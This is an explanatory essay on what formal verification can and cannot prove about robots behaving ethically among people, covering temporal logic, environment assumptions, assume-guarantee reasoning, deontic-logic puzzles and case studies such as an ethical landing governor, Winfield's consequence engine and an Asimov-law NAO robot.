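# What formal verification can and cannot guarantee about the ethical behaviour of robots among people

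## What does it mean to prove that a robot behaves well?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. The proof is about a model of the system and covers every behaviour the model allows. For example, it can show that aircraft control software is never in its take-off and landing modes at the same time. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied the same methods to robots that work among people, sometimes with ethical requirements such as keeping a person away from danger. Advocates say that verification gives an assurance that no amount of testing can. Critics respond that a home or a hospital ward is very different from the models in which such proofs hold.

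It has three ingredients. A model of the robot lists the conditions the robot can be in and the rules that take it from one to the next. A model of the environment does the same for everything around the robot: doors, obstacles, people, and the link between these things and the robot's sensors. The specification is the property to prove, in a formal language. With R for the robot model, E for the environment model and φ for the specification, the claim reads:

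R ∥ E ⊨ φ

The formula means that the robot model, running together with the environment model, satisfies the specification in every possible run. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, define formal verification as assessing whether a logical specification holds of "a particular formal description of the system in question". The formula includes the people around the robot only through E, which is somebody's account of them.

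Specifications for robots mostly use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In its linear form, G means "always" and F means "eventually". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that patrols an office floor. "G wifi" requires the robot to stay within range of the wireless network at all times, and "GF kitchen" requires it to keep returning to the kitchen forever.

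### A robot in a corridor

For example, a delivery robot might work in a hospital corridor with one doorway. A light beam crosses the doorway at hip height, and the rule is "never move while a person is in the doorway". In each step of the model, a person may enter the doorway, leave it or do neither. The robot then reads the beam, and it moves if the beam is clear and stands still if something breaks it. At the end of the step, the model records whether a person is in the doorway and whether the robot is moving, which gives four possible states.

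| State | Doorway | Robot | Can the model reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | still | yes, the run starts here |
| B | empty | moving | yes |
| C | person | still | yes |
| D | person | moving | no |

The rule becomes G ¬(person ∧ moving), meaning that the robot never moves while a person is in the doorway. The check starts in state A and follows every possible step. If nobody enters, the beam is clear and the robot moves, which is state B. If somebody enters, the beam breaks and the robot stands still, which is state C. The same two outcomes are possible from B. From C, the person either stays, which leads back to C, or leaves, which leads to B. No step leads to D, so the rule holds. The check takes a minute on paper and covers runs of any length, because every run is a path through A, B and C.

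That model relies on two easily overlooked claims about the world: that the beam breaks whenever a person is in the doorway, and that nobody enters between the robot's reading of the beam and the end of the step. Such claims are called environment assumptions, conditions that a proof takes for granted.

Suppose a patient falls and crawls through the doorway underneath the beam. The beam stays clear, so the robot moves, and the corridor is in state D. The proof of R ∥ E ⊨ φ is still correct, because E contains no crawling patients. If we add crawling to the environment model and call the result E′, the claim R ∥ E′ ⊨ φ is false, and the same search finds the violation in a single step. But someone has to think of adding crawling first. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) reports a milder case from the laboratory,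 where a robot's gripper sometimes dropped objects that the formal model assumed it would hold.

One school of verification builds this limit into the property it proves. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace the claim that nothing bad ever happens with the claim that the robot's decision-making program never believes that something bad happens, where a "belief" is an item of information the program has stored. They then check the program against every combination of inputs it could receive, whatever is happening in the world. The corridor robot passes this test even with the patient on the floor, because its stored information is that the doorway is empty. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the system's decisions and not their external effects. They argue that a proof about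 effects would rest on assumptions hidden in a model of the world, which users, and even the modellers, might not know about. This argument has some merit, and a property about decisions is also the natural one for asking whether a robot would choose as a competent human operator would, given the same information, but proving it does not protect the patient. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that checks on decisions assume correct sensors, and *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a verified safety component for robots, leaves open whether its translation of sensor data into beliefs is right.

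### Ways of checking, and what each gives up

The search through states A to D was a small case of model checking. Software explores every state the model can reach, and either confirms that the specification holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps in which it fails. The process is automatic once the model exists, which probably explains its popularity. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) counted model checking in 130 of 181 papers. The main difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each added yes-or-no fact. A building with thirty doorways, each empty or not, has more than a billion combinations, even without counting the robot's own states.

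Theorem proving derives the property step by step from axioms about the system, instead of enumerating states. Software checks the steps and finds many of them. The method can therefore handle infinitely many states, such as all positions and speeds of a vehicle. Luckcuck cites a proof that a ground rover will not collide with fixed or moving obstacles, in which the tool carried out 85% of the steps automatically. Theorem proving requires expertise, and its results are hard to explain to people who don't know the mathematics.

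Synthesis constructs a controller rather than checking an existing one. The engineer supplies a specification and assumptions about the environment, and an algorithm builds a controller that satisfies the specification whenever the assumptions hold. If such a controller exists, the specification is "realisable".

Runtime monitoring checks the robot while it works, without changing its design, so that a violation can trigger an alarm or a safe stop. Testing tries a selection of situations, in simulation or with real people, and records what happens. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

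*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) ranks these approaches from most to least exhaustive as synthesis, formal verification at design time, monitoring and testing. Realism runs roughly the opposite way, because an exhaustive search is feasible only when the model leaves out most of the world. Webster and colleagues' study of a robot that hands a table leg to a human co-worker illustrates this trade-off. The formal analysis covered every run of its model, the main simulation covered 500 runs, and the physical trials covered 100 handovers to ten volunteers. But the formal model contained no speeds or distances, so it could not be used to check three of the eight requirements, which concerned the robot's speed and its closeness to the person. The robot broke one of these three, a requirement that it start in a restricted speed mode,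 in 63 of the 500 simulated runs.

"Sound" has a narrow meaning in formal verification. A method is sound if every property it reports as holding in a model does hold in that model. A sound method applied to the corridor model without crawling patients correctly returns "verified".

This is why engineers separate verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the model capture what people want and what the world is like. Luckcuck cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's version: "Am I building the product right?" as against "Am I building the right product?" No proof can do the validation. In the corridor example, the environment model may be wrong, as with the crawling patient, or the rule may be wrong. If the person in the doorway has collapsed and the robot is carrying the emergency kit, standing still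 is poor behaviour, yet a flawless proof guarantees that the robot will do it. Dennis and Fisher make the same distinction about their own program, which ranks a robot's options by ethical rules. They proved that it followed the rules, but say that they did not validate whether the rules matched the values of the people concerned.

Validation depends on evidence from outside the proof. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes formal reasoning, which establishes properties within a model, from empirical evaluation, which examines how well the model corresponds to the environment. Neither can replace the other, because even a thousand successful trials do not prove that a rule always holds, and proving the rule does not make the model more accurate.

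### Never doing harm and eventually doing good

The corridor rule is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching the far end of the corridor. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made it exact. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) notes that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to refute a safety property for good, but never enough to refute a liveness property, because any beginning can still continue in a way that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

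Ethical prohibitions tend to become safety properties, and duties to help tend to become liveness properties. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) states that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies a rule against moving while a person is in the doorway. A robot can therefore satisfy a whole list of verified prohibitions and still help no one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car joining a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is impractical on a busy road.

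A liveness property guarantees that something eventually happens, but it may happen too late. If a care robot is only required to fetch help eventually, it meets its specification even if it takes a week. Adding a deadline fixes this and turns the requirement into a safety property, because a missed deadline can be detected after a finite time.

Liveness is also harder to guarantee around people. The corridor robot does not satisfy "eventually reach the far end", because a person could stand in the doorway forever. A model checker would return a run in which this happens and the robot enters state C and stays there. The obvious remedy is to assume that nobody blocks the doorway forever.

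### If the assumption holds

This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The claim has the form A ⇒ G, meaning that if the assumption A holds, the system guarantees G. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of thirty specialists, describe it as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. It lets teams divide a proof between them. One team can prove that the beam breaks for every person who enters, and another can prove that the robot obeys the rule if the beam does so. Together, these results prove that the robot obeys the rule. The method also puts the assumptions in writing, where others can dispute them.

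The catch is in the logic. An implication with a false first half is true whatever its second half may be. When the patient crawls in, "if the beam breaks for every person, the robot never moves while a person is in the doorway" remains true, and it gives no information about whether the robot will stop. It might stop by luck. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the whole step from paper to world as a formula, which in words runs:

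(the model satisfies the guarantee) and (the assumptions are true of this robot in this place) ⇒ (the real robot satisfies the guarantee)

Mathematics can prove that a robot behaves well if certain assumptions hold, but someone has to check those assumptions against the world, which is hard when nobody has written them down. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as the choice of abstraction, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were even rarer, though this is weaker evidence because the survey left out research on human interaction.

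A controller can satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. Suppose that an algorithm synthesises the corridor robot's controller from the requirement "if people always eventually leave the doorway, the robot eventually reaches the far end". The controller could satisfy this by parking the robot where it traps a person in the doorway. The assumption is then false, so the implication is true, and the stationary robot has broken no safety rule. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe this as a known hazard of synthesis and screen their specifications for it. They also inspect each finished controller for related defects. Some of the controllers they synthesised from realisable specifications could enter cycles from which the robot could not reach its goal.

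### Open social environments

A proof about any robot depends on assumptions. For a robot arm behind a factory fence, engineers can list those assumptions, and the fence helps to keep them true. An open social environment is a setting shared with people in which nobody can list all the possible situations, participants and norms in advance. A proof about a robot in such a setting depends on a model of the surroundings, a written version of the norms, and assumptions about the people, any of which can be wrong.

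A robot's surroundings change, often without anyone telling the engineers. Researchers checked the decision rules of one domestic assistant, the Care-O-bot, in a test house full of sensors. Farrell and colleagues, who discuss this work, list changing home environments and the diversity of the people with a stake in the robot's behaviour among the problems still open.

Norms are hard to list for a different reason. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that the positions and speeds of a robot and a person, which specifications usually describe, do not capture requirements such as respecting cultural norms or giving a rehabilitation patient enough help without giving too much. An engineer has to find a measurable substitute for "too much", and the proof then applies to that substitute.

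People differ, so no model of a typical person is adequate, and they also change in response to the robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that people grow less cautious around machines as they get used to them. In the corridor, this affects the second assumption, that nobody steps in after the robot has read the beam. Nurses who are wary of a new robot may well act as it assumes. But after some months of seeing the robot stop every time, they have good reason to step out later and later, until one of them does so after the reading.

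## What has been proved about ethical robots so far?

Researchers have proved that several robots, or the programs that control them, follow an ethical code. Nearly all the theorems concern a single component, which chooses among a few possible actions after another part of the system has labelled each action with its likely harms. The theorems establish that the component chooses correctly given those labels, but not that the labels are accurate or that the code is a good one.

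### Ethics by logic

In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed a mechanised deontic logic for robots. A deontic logic expresses what an agent must, may and must not do, and in a mechanised one, software constructs the proofs. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a logic that people have chosen for it. The robot should also perform every obligatory action, unless its obligations tie or conflict.

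The engineers first write an ethical code as formulas. The code may mix theories, for instance a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. They then add formulas for general facts, such as the order of moments in time, and for the particular setting, such as the floor plan of a hospital. Before each meaningful action, the robot needs a proof from these formulas that the action is permissible. If the logic cannot settle a case, a person takes over with the help of an interactive prover. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that proof is the best basis for trust, because a robot that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one. Their argument is sound for whatever follows from the formulas, but a proof does not show whether the formulas are still accurate, for example whether the floor plan still matches the building.

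In 2008, the roboticist Ronald Arkin took a different approach with an "ethical governor" for armed robots. Dennis and Slavkovik describe it in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* as a separate module that intercepts a targeting system's commands. When a command involves lethal force, the governor gathers evidence about the situation and checks the command against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes any command that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. A later version adapted the design for healthcare. The governor's reasoning was not based on formal logic, so its conclusions lacked the assurance of a proof. However, Arkin explicitly assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war", an assumption that Dennis and Slavkovik find mostly unstated in later work.

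Many later researchers kept the separate module, or ethical layer, because a small program with a few well-defined inputs is much easier to verify than a whole robot.

### An aircraft in an emergency

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster built a prototype for an uncrewed aircraft in 2013 and published a fuller study in 2016. They put the governor inside the aircraft's decision-making program, where it ranks plans instead of vetoing them. In normal flight the aircraft follows stored plans that obey the Rules of the Air, for example by turning right when another aircraft approaches head-on. The governor ranks plans only when no stored plan applies or the stored plans have failed. A planner then proposes new routes and notes which ethical principles each may violate.

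The ranking uses an ethical policy, which Dennis and Fisher define as a pair ⟨E, ≥⟩, where E is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order on them. For any two principles, either violating one is worse than violating the other, or the two violations are equally bad. The aircraft's policy has four principles, and the worst violation is harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

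Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the 2013 paper, give the rule for comparing two plans. In effect, the program counts each plan's violations at the gravest rank, and the plan with fewer wins. If the counts are equal, the program moves down one rank and counts again. Two plans that match all the way down are equally ethical. In one scenario the aircraft runs low on fuel and has three places to land, with higher numbers for graver violations:

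| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The program rules out the field with people at rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, and the program rules out the field with power lines at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. The program records only that a plan risks violating a principle, not how likely or how great the harm is. It therefore treats a field with one person at the far end like a crowded one, and it would allow any amount of property damage to avoid a slight risk to one person.

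In the 2016 study, the options also included an empty field, where landing violates nothing. The researchers used a model checker to confirm that, for every combination of available sites, the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available, and that its other choices match what they wanted.

The 2013 paper checked a different emergency, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and fails to give way. The model allowed the aircraft to appear or vanish at any point, so the search covered every order in which the escape plans might fail. The paper proved that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. The search covered 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property.

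These theorems take the plans, the violations attached to each plan and the ranking as given. If the planner fails to detect people in a field, the aircraft may land there, and the theorem still holds. The prototype had no real planner, only routes that the researchers had written by hand for each scenario. They also assumed that the designers know every context in advance, such as each phase of flight, and that the stored plans for normal operation are already ethical.

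An apparent misprint in the 2013 paper shows how much the aircraft's behaviour depends on the ranking. In another scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight into a crewed aircraft. The text ranks a collision with the crewed aircraft as the gravest violation, at 4, and damage to the aircraft itself as the mildest, at 1, and the aircraft turns left. The program listing has the same four numbers in reverse order. Under the paper's comparison rule, an aircraft using the reversed numbers would continue straight into the crewed one. The theorem would still hold, because this would be the least unethical plan according to the policy. Dennis and colleagues conclude that "the agent will always make the most ethical choices", which is true only relative to the policy and the planner's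 notes.

### A robot that simulates its actions first

Unlike the aircraft, which was given its predictions, the robot described in *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) makes its own. It carries a simulator, called a "consequence engine", that contains models of the surroundings, the robot and others nearby, as well as a copy of the robot's controller. The engine simulates each possible next action, scores the outcome for everyone involved, and passes the scores to an ethical rule. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) reports that the engine can typically work through 30 actions every half second.

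Suppose that a person is walking towards a hole in the pavement and the robot is nearby. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, score the possible actions from 0, completely safe, to 10, very dangerous:

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
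| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls into the hole |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person. Here it moves ahead to the right and bumps into the person at low speed.

Winfield's group tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The hole was a marked area whose position the researchers gave to the ethical robot, and a second robot that could not detect the hole stood in for the person. In the first trial, the ethical robot was alone and avoided the hole. In the second, the stand-in drove straight towards the hole, and the ethical robot left its own path to intercept it. This worked in every run. But the rescue relied on the stand-in's own collision avoidance,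 which turned it away from the hole when the ethical robot came close. A person might step around the robot and keep walking towards the hole.

For the third trial the researchers added a second stand-in for a person, and both stand-ins approached the hole at about the same time. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014), a blog post about the experiments, reports 33 runs. The robot rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It had time to rescue one, but it sometimes started towards one stand-in, switched to the other and reached neither, which Winfield calls dithering. The engine made a fresh decision every half second and kept no memory of the last one. The researchers had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought that ethicists, not engineers, should write it. Winfield and colleagues thought that making the robot stick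 to its first decision, an obvious remedy, would be just as bad.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, then examined what a model checker could prove about such an engine. Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works on Java programs, so they rewrote the engine in Java. The physical robot's engine had added up weighted scores for its goal and for everyone's safety, whereas the new version first kept the actions that were best for people and only then considered the robot. They also replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

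AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because in this model somebody sometimes does. In several situations the hole lies between the robot and the person, and the robot cannot cross it. AJPF did prove that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to that person, the robot never comes to believe that the person has fallen in. "Believes" again refers to the information that the program has stored.

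Even the conditional theorem held partly because of the layout. Dennis and colleagues would have expected it to fail when both people approached the hole at once, since the robot would have to leave one of them at risk. But the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person whenever both were in danger. The safe-path condition was then false for that person, so the theorem did not apply to them.

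The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. On the grid, the first person never falls into the hole and the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot therefore always saves at least one of them, whereas the physical robot had saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. PRISM's figure is exact for the grid but would have been a poor forecast for the laboratory. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can cross the whole area in one step. The people in the model also move differently from the laboratory stand-ins, which headed steadily for the hole.

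The researchers got the most general result by removing the surroundings. They gave the engine four abstract actions and assigned each action any subset of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision and the robot in a collision. There are 16 possible subsets for each action and 65,536 combinations for the four actions, and AJPF checked them all. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the person in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other action. A second theorem shows that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative does the same or harms a person.

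These theorems hold for every possible set of predictions, including false ones. They also concern one choice at a time. A robot could switch between two people until both had fallen into the hole and still satisfy the theorems, as long as each choice was among the least bad at that moment. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine cannot foresee that an action may leave it with only unethical options later. They add that it judges an outcome equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for many situations, such as when privacy competes with a duty to report in a home.

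### Asimov's laws under a model checker

The 2015 study verified a rewritten engine because the original program was too closely tied to the rest of the robot's software. Four years later, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues designed the robot's program with verification in mind. They wrote its ethical rules in a restricted style of Python, a language common in robotics, and a tool automatically translated the rules for AJPF.

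Bremner and colleagues used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as their code of ethics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are familiar and simple, and do not recommend them for real robots. They note that the laws give no guidance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

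The ethical layer receives possible tasks from the robot's ordinary controller. A simulation module predicts how close each task will bring the person and the robot to danger. If every task leaves the person too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each sending the robot to a different point on the person's path. The decision module then compares the tasks, first by danger to the person, then by how well they fulfil the order, and then by danger to the robot. A recorder logs the predictions and the reasoning for later inspection.

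The tests used two NAO humanoid robots, one of them standing in for a person, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with one dangerous and one safe object. The ethical robot obeyed when the stand-in ordered it to go to the dangerous object, but if the stand-in was itself walking towards that object, the robot blocked its path before obeying. Bremner and colleagues present five such demonstrations, showing a single representative run of each. Conditions were favourable, since cameras around the arena supplied everyone's position and the simulation assumed that a person walks in a straight line towards an object. The stand-in also moved at only about two centimetres per second, half the speed of the ethical robot. A person at normal walking pace would cross the arena in two or three seconds, and the ethical layer updated its choice only about once per second.

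For the proof, the researchers isolated the decision module and replaced the simulated predictions with every possible set of comparisons. With two tasks, each law can favour the first, favour the second or rate them equal. This gives 27 combinations for the three laws, before counting some additional rules that break ties. The model had 1,192 states, and AJPF needed less than a minute to prove each of three theorems:

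- The module never selects a task if the alternative would keep the person further from danger, once differences too small to matter are set aside.
- If the selected task fulfils the order less well than the alternative, the alternative puts the person in more danger.
- If the selected task puts the robot in more danger than the alternative, the alternative either fulfils the order less well or puts the person in more danger.

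A third task made the problem much harder. Three tasks form three pairs, so the laws alone allow 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and the researchers stopped the search after a week. They also tried to prove that the module always eventually selects a task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample. Because the comparisons are unrestricted, they can form a cycle in which the first task is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. No task is then the best, so the module selects nothing.

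Bremner and colleagues therefore added the assumption that comparisons never form a circle. AJPF then proved all the theorems for three tasks, in a model of about 1.7 million states. The three theorems about the laws took between 64 and 76 hours each on a desktop computer. The assumption holds for these laws because they compare distances, which cannot form a circle. A code that compares tasks by their effect on someone's dignity would need a separate argument. The researchers consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but in the rescue demonstrations the module compared five: the two objects and three points on the stand-in's path. The result very probably extends to five because the module compares tasks in pairs, but AJPF did not check that case.

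The proof does not cover the predictions, the cameras' tracking of where everyone is, or the thresholds for when a danger counts. In most of the demonstrations, the robot treated any position more than 1.5 metres from the dangerous object as equally safe, and Bremner and colleagues point out that such numbers encode part of the robot's ethics. The checker also worked on a translation of the Python rules rather than the running program, so the researchers recommend a checker that reads Python directly.

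Bremner and colleagues believe that this was the first formally verified ethical robot, "in a simple laboratory test scenario". They accept that their proof, like others about a robot's decisions, covers the robot's reasons for acting and cannot guarantee a good outcome. If the robot failed to reach a person in time, the proof would largely rule out a mistake in the ranking of tasks, and investigators could see from the log which predictions the robot relied on.

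### Correct code and correct choices

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties they have proved into two classes. The first covers the correctness of the implementation, which in many cases means that the program always selects the least unethical option according to its theory. The Asimov theorems belong to this class. The second covers behaviour in named scenarios where people have already agreed on the right answer, such as the aircraft's choice of landing site or the requirement that a smart home always evacuate in a fire. The smart-home property failed even though the rules looked reasonable.

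Checking an implementation property covers every input but doesn't test whether the designers' code of ethics is right. The reversed ranking in the aircraft paper would pass such a check. It would fail a scenario check if somebody had specified that the aircraft must not drive into a crewed one when it could turn into the runway lights instead. Dennis and Fisher compare scenario properties to validation because they test whether the designers have chosen the right rules. The comparison is fair, provided one remembers that people have to supply the expected answers and that the check covers only the scenarios somebody has described.

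Dilemmas are difficult for both classes. Dennis and Fisher note that people disagree about many variants of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. Without an agreed answer, there is no scenario property to prove. There may still be weaker properties to prove. People who disagree about which of two strangers a robot should save can probably agree that it should save at least one if it has time. Winfield's robot violated that requirement in 14 of 33 runs.

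### From 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Bremner and colleagues knew of only two groups besides their own that had given real robots moral principles. In a 2025 talk, *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, Dennis cites four surveys of implemented ethical agents, though not all of these agents control robots. The range of theories has also widened. Juno, a system that Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues presented in 2021, can run several ethical theories within the same verification framework. One is the principle of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end but not as the means to it.

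The form of the theorems has changed much less. Dennis still uses the 2019 Asimov layer to illustrate a proof of correct implementation. The research question has changed more noticeably. The early papers were meant to show that an ethical program could be verified at all. Dennis now asks which properties such a program should have, and observes that the field has few standard examples, no widely accepted benchmarks and no standard list of properties. This makes two "verified" systems hard to compare, since each may have satisfied a different requirement chosen by its own designers. She proposes collecting test cases under headings such as privacy, trade-offs between values and justified rule-breaking.

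Another property on her list concerns fanaticism, a problem for programs designed to handle uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Roughly, a theory assigned a very low probability can still determine the program's choice if the stakes are enormous under that theory. Unlike the theorems about Asimov's laws, a proof that a program avoids this problem would not depend on any single moral theory being correct.

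Perception remains a weak point. Dennis lists "ethical situational awareness", roughly a robot's ability to detect the facts that matter morally, among the open complications. She also lists uncertainty and planning, both of which were missing from the aircraft's ranking and the consequence engine's single-step choices.

None of the three systems has left the laboratory or the simulator to work among the public. In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that no real-world ethical robots existed and that there would probably be none for some years. He considers ethical standards for the people who design and use robots much more pressing.

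## Can a moral rule become a formula without changing its meaning?

Sometimes a moral rule keeps its meaning as a formula, but often the formula permits or forbids something its writers did not intend, and they may not notice this by reading it. The robot that followed Asimov's laws was an easy case because "keep people away from danger" became a comparison of distances. Most norms contain an "ought", an exception or a word such as "consent", and each of these can lose part of its meaning when translated into a formula.

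### Two puzzles about "ought"

Deontic logic writes "it ought to be that p" as O p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains the standard system through possible worlds: O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, meaning every world where everything obligatory happens. In this system, O p and O ¬p are never both true. Whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory, so if p implies q, then O p implies O q.

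The Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that this extension has strange results. His example was about posting or burning a letter, but the same problem arises for a hospital robot. "The robot delivers the medicine" logically implies "the robot delivers the medicine or throws it away", because "p or q" is true whenever p is. So if the robot ought to deliver the medicine, it ought to deliver it or throw it away, and it can meet this new obligation by throwing the medicine away. A common and correct reply is that the robot has still broken the original obligation, but this helps the patient only if the robot also checks its actions against that obligation.

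The problem is worse when two obligations conflict. Suppose a robot ought to call an ambulance and also ought not to call one. The duty to call can be weakened to a duty to call or lock the doors. Combining this with the duty not to call produces a duty to lock the doors, and the same steps work for any other action. The logicians van der Torre and Tan block this by dividing a derivation into two phases, so that obligations can be combined only in the first and weakened only in the second. A duty to deliver medicine can still be weakened to a duty to deliver it or throw it away, but the weaker duty can no longer combine with another obligation to produce an order to throw the medicine away.

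Roderick Chisholm described a harder puzzle in 1963. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply after somebody has broken another obligation. Robots will need these too, such as a duty to report that they have knocked someone over. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a version in which you promise to help a friend on Friday and will see her again on Saturday:

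| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| You ought to keep your promise. | O k |
| It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise. | O(k → ¬a) |
| If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise. | ¬k → O a |
| You do not keep it. | ¬k |

The four sentences can all be true of an ordinary situation, but their formulas contradict each other in the standard system. The top two formulas imply that you ought not to apologise, the bottom two imply that you ought to, and the system does not allow both.

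One possible repair is to allow conflicting obligations. But the conflict then remains, although nothing in the story suggests a real dilemma, and by the ambulance argument everything becomes obligatory. Another is to rewrite the third formula as O(¬k → a), so that it has the same form as the second. This removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from O k alone. You keep your promise in every acceptable world, so there are no acceptable worlds in which you break it, and any claim about what happens in such worlds is trivially true. By the same reasoning, if you break your promise, you ought to steal your friend's car.

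José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a more sophisticated repair in 2002. They replaced the ordinary "if" with a conditional obligation, O(B/A), which means that B ought to be the case in any context where A is settled and B is possible. From the four sentences they derive an ideal obligation to keep the promise and not apologise, and an actual obligation to apologise, without contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. The choice would matter for a robot because, in their system, what is settled depends partly on what the agent has decided. A robot guided only by actual obligations could therefore escape a duty by deciding not to perform it.

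### The smart home that would not evacuate

Both puzzles concern the logic itself. Dennis and Fisher report a failure in a working program that used a different formalism, with numbers for good and bad consequences. The program controlled a smart home and followed the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. In their version, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

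1. The action itself does not have negative utility.
2. None of its intended consequences is negative.
3. At least one intended consequence is positive.
4. No negative consequence is a causal means to a positive one.
5. The total utility of the consequences is positive.

In the example, the house is on fire and it is dark outside. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Four causal rules describe what follows. The lights are on if the home turns them on. People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight. They leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see. They are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house. The designers gave "lights on" a utility of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and "people safe" a utility of +10.

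| Option | Lights on (−1) | People safe (+10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | 0 |
| Lights only | yes | no | −1 |
| Evacuation attempt only | no | no, because they cannot see the way out | 0 |
| Both | yes | yes | +9 |

Doing both is obviously right, and the designers expected the program to choose it, but the program forbade it under condition 4. To decide whether one thing causes another, the program switches the first off, leaves the rest of the model unchanged and recalculates. With the lights off, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. "Lights on" is therefore a cause of "people safe". Because "lights on" has negative utility, it counts as a negative means to a good end, which condition 4 forbids even though the option's total utility is +9. The other three options fail because their totals are not positive, so the home does not evacuate anyone.

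Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4, but in the simplified model they print, the evacuation also fails conditions 2 and 3. It fails condition 2 because the model lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights. It fails condition 3 because the only other intended consequence, people leaving the house, has no utility of its own, so no intended consequence is positive. Dennis's lecture slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, give fuller utilities, including −1 for people leaving the house. With those utilities, condition 4 would forbid the evacuation even in daylight, because leaving is itself a negative means to safety.

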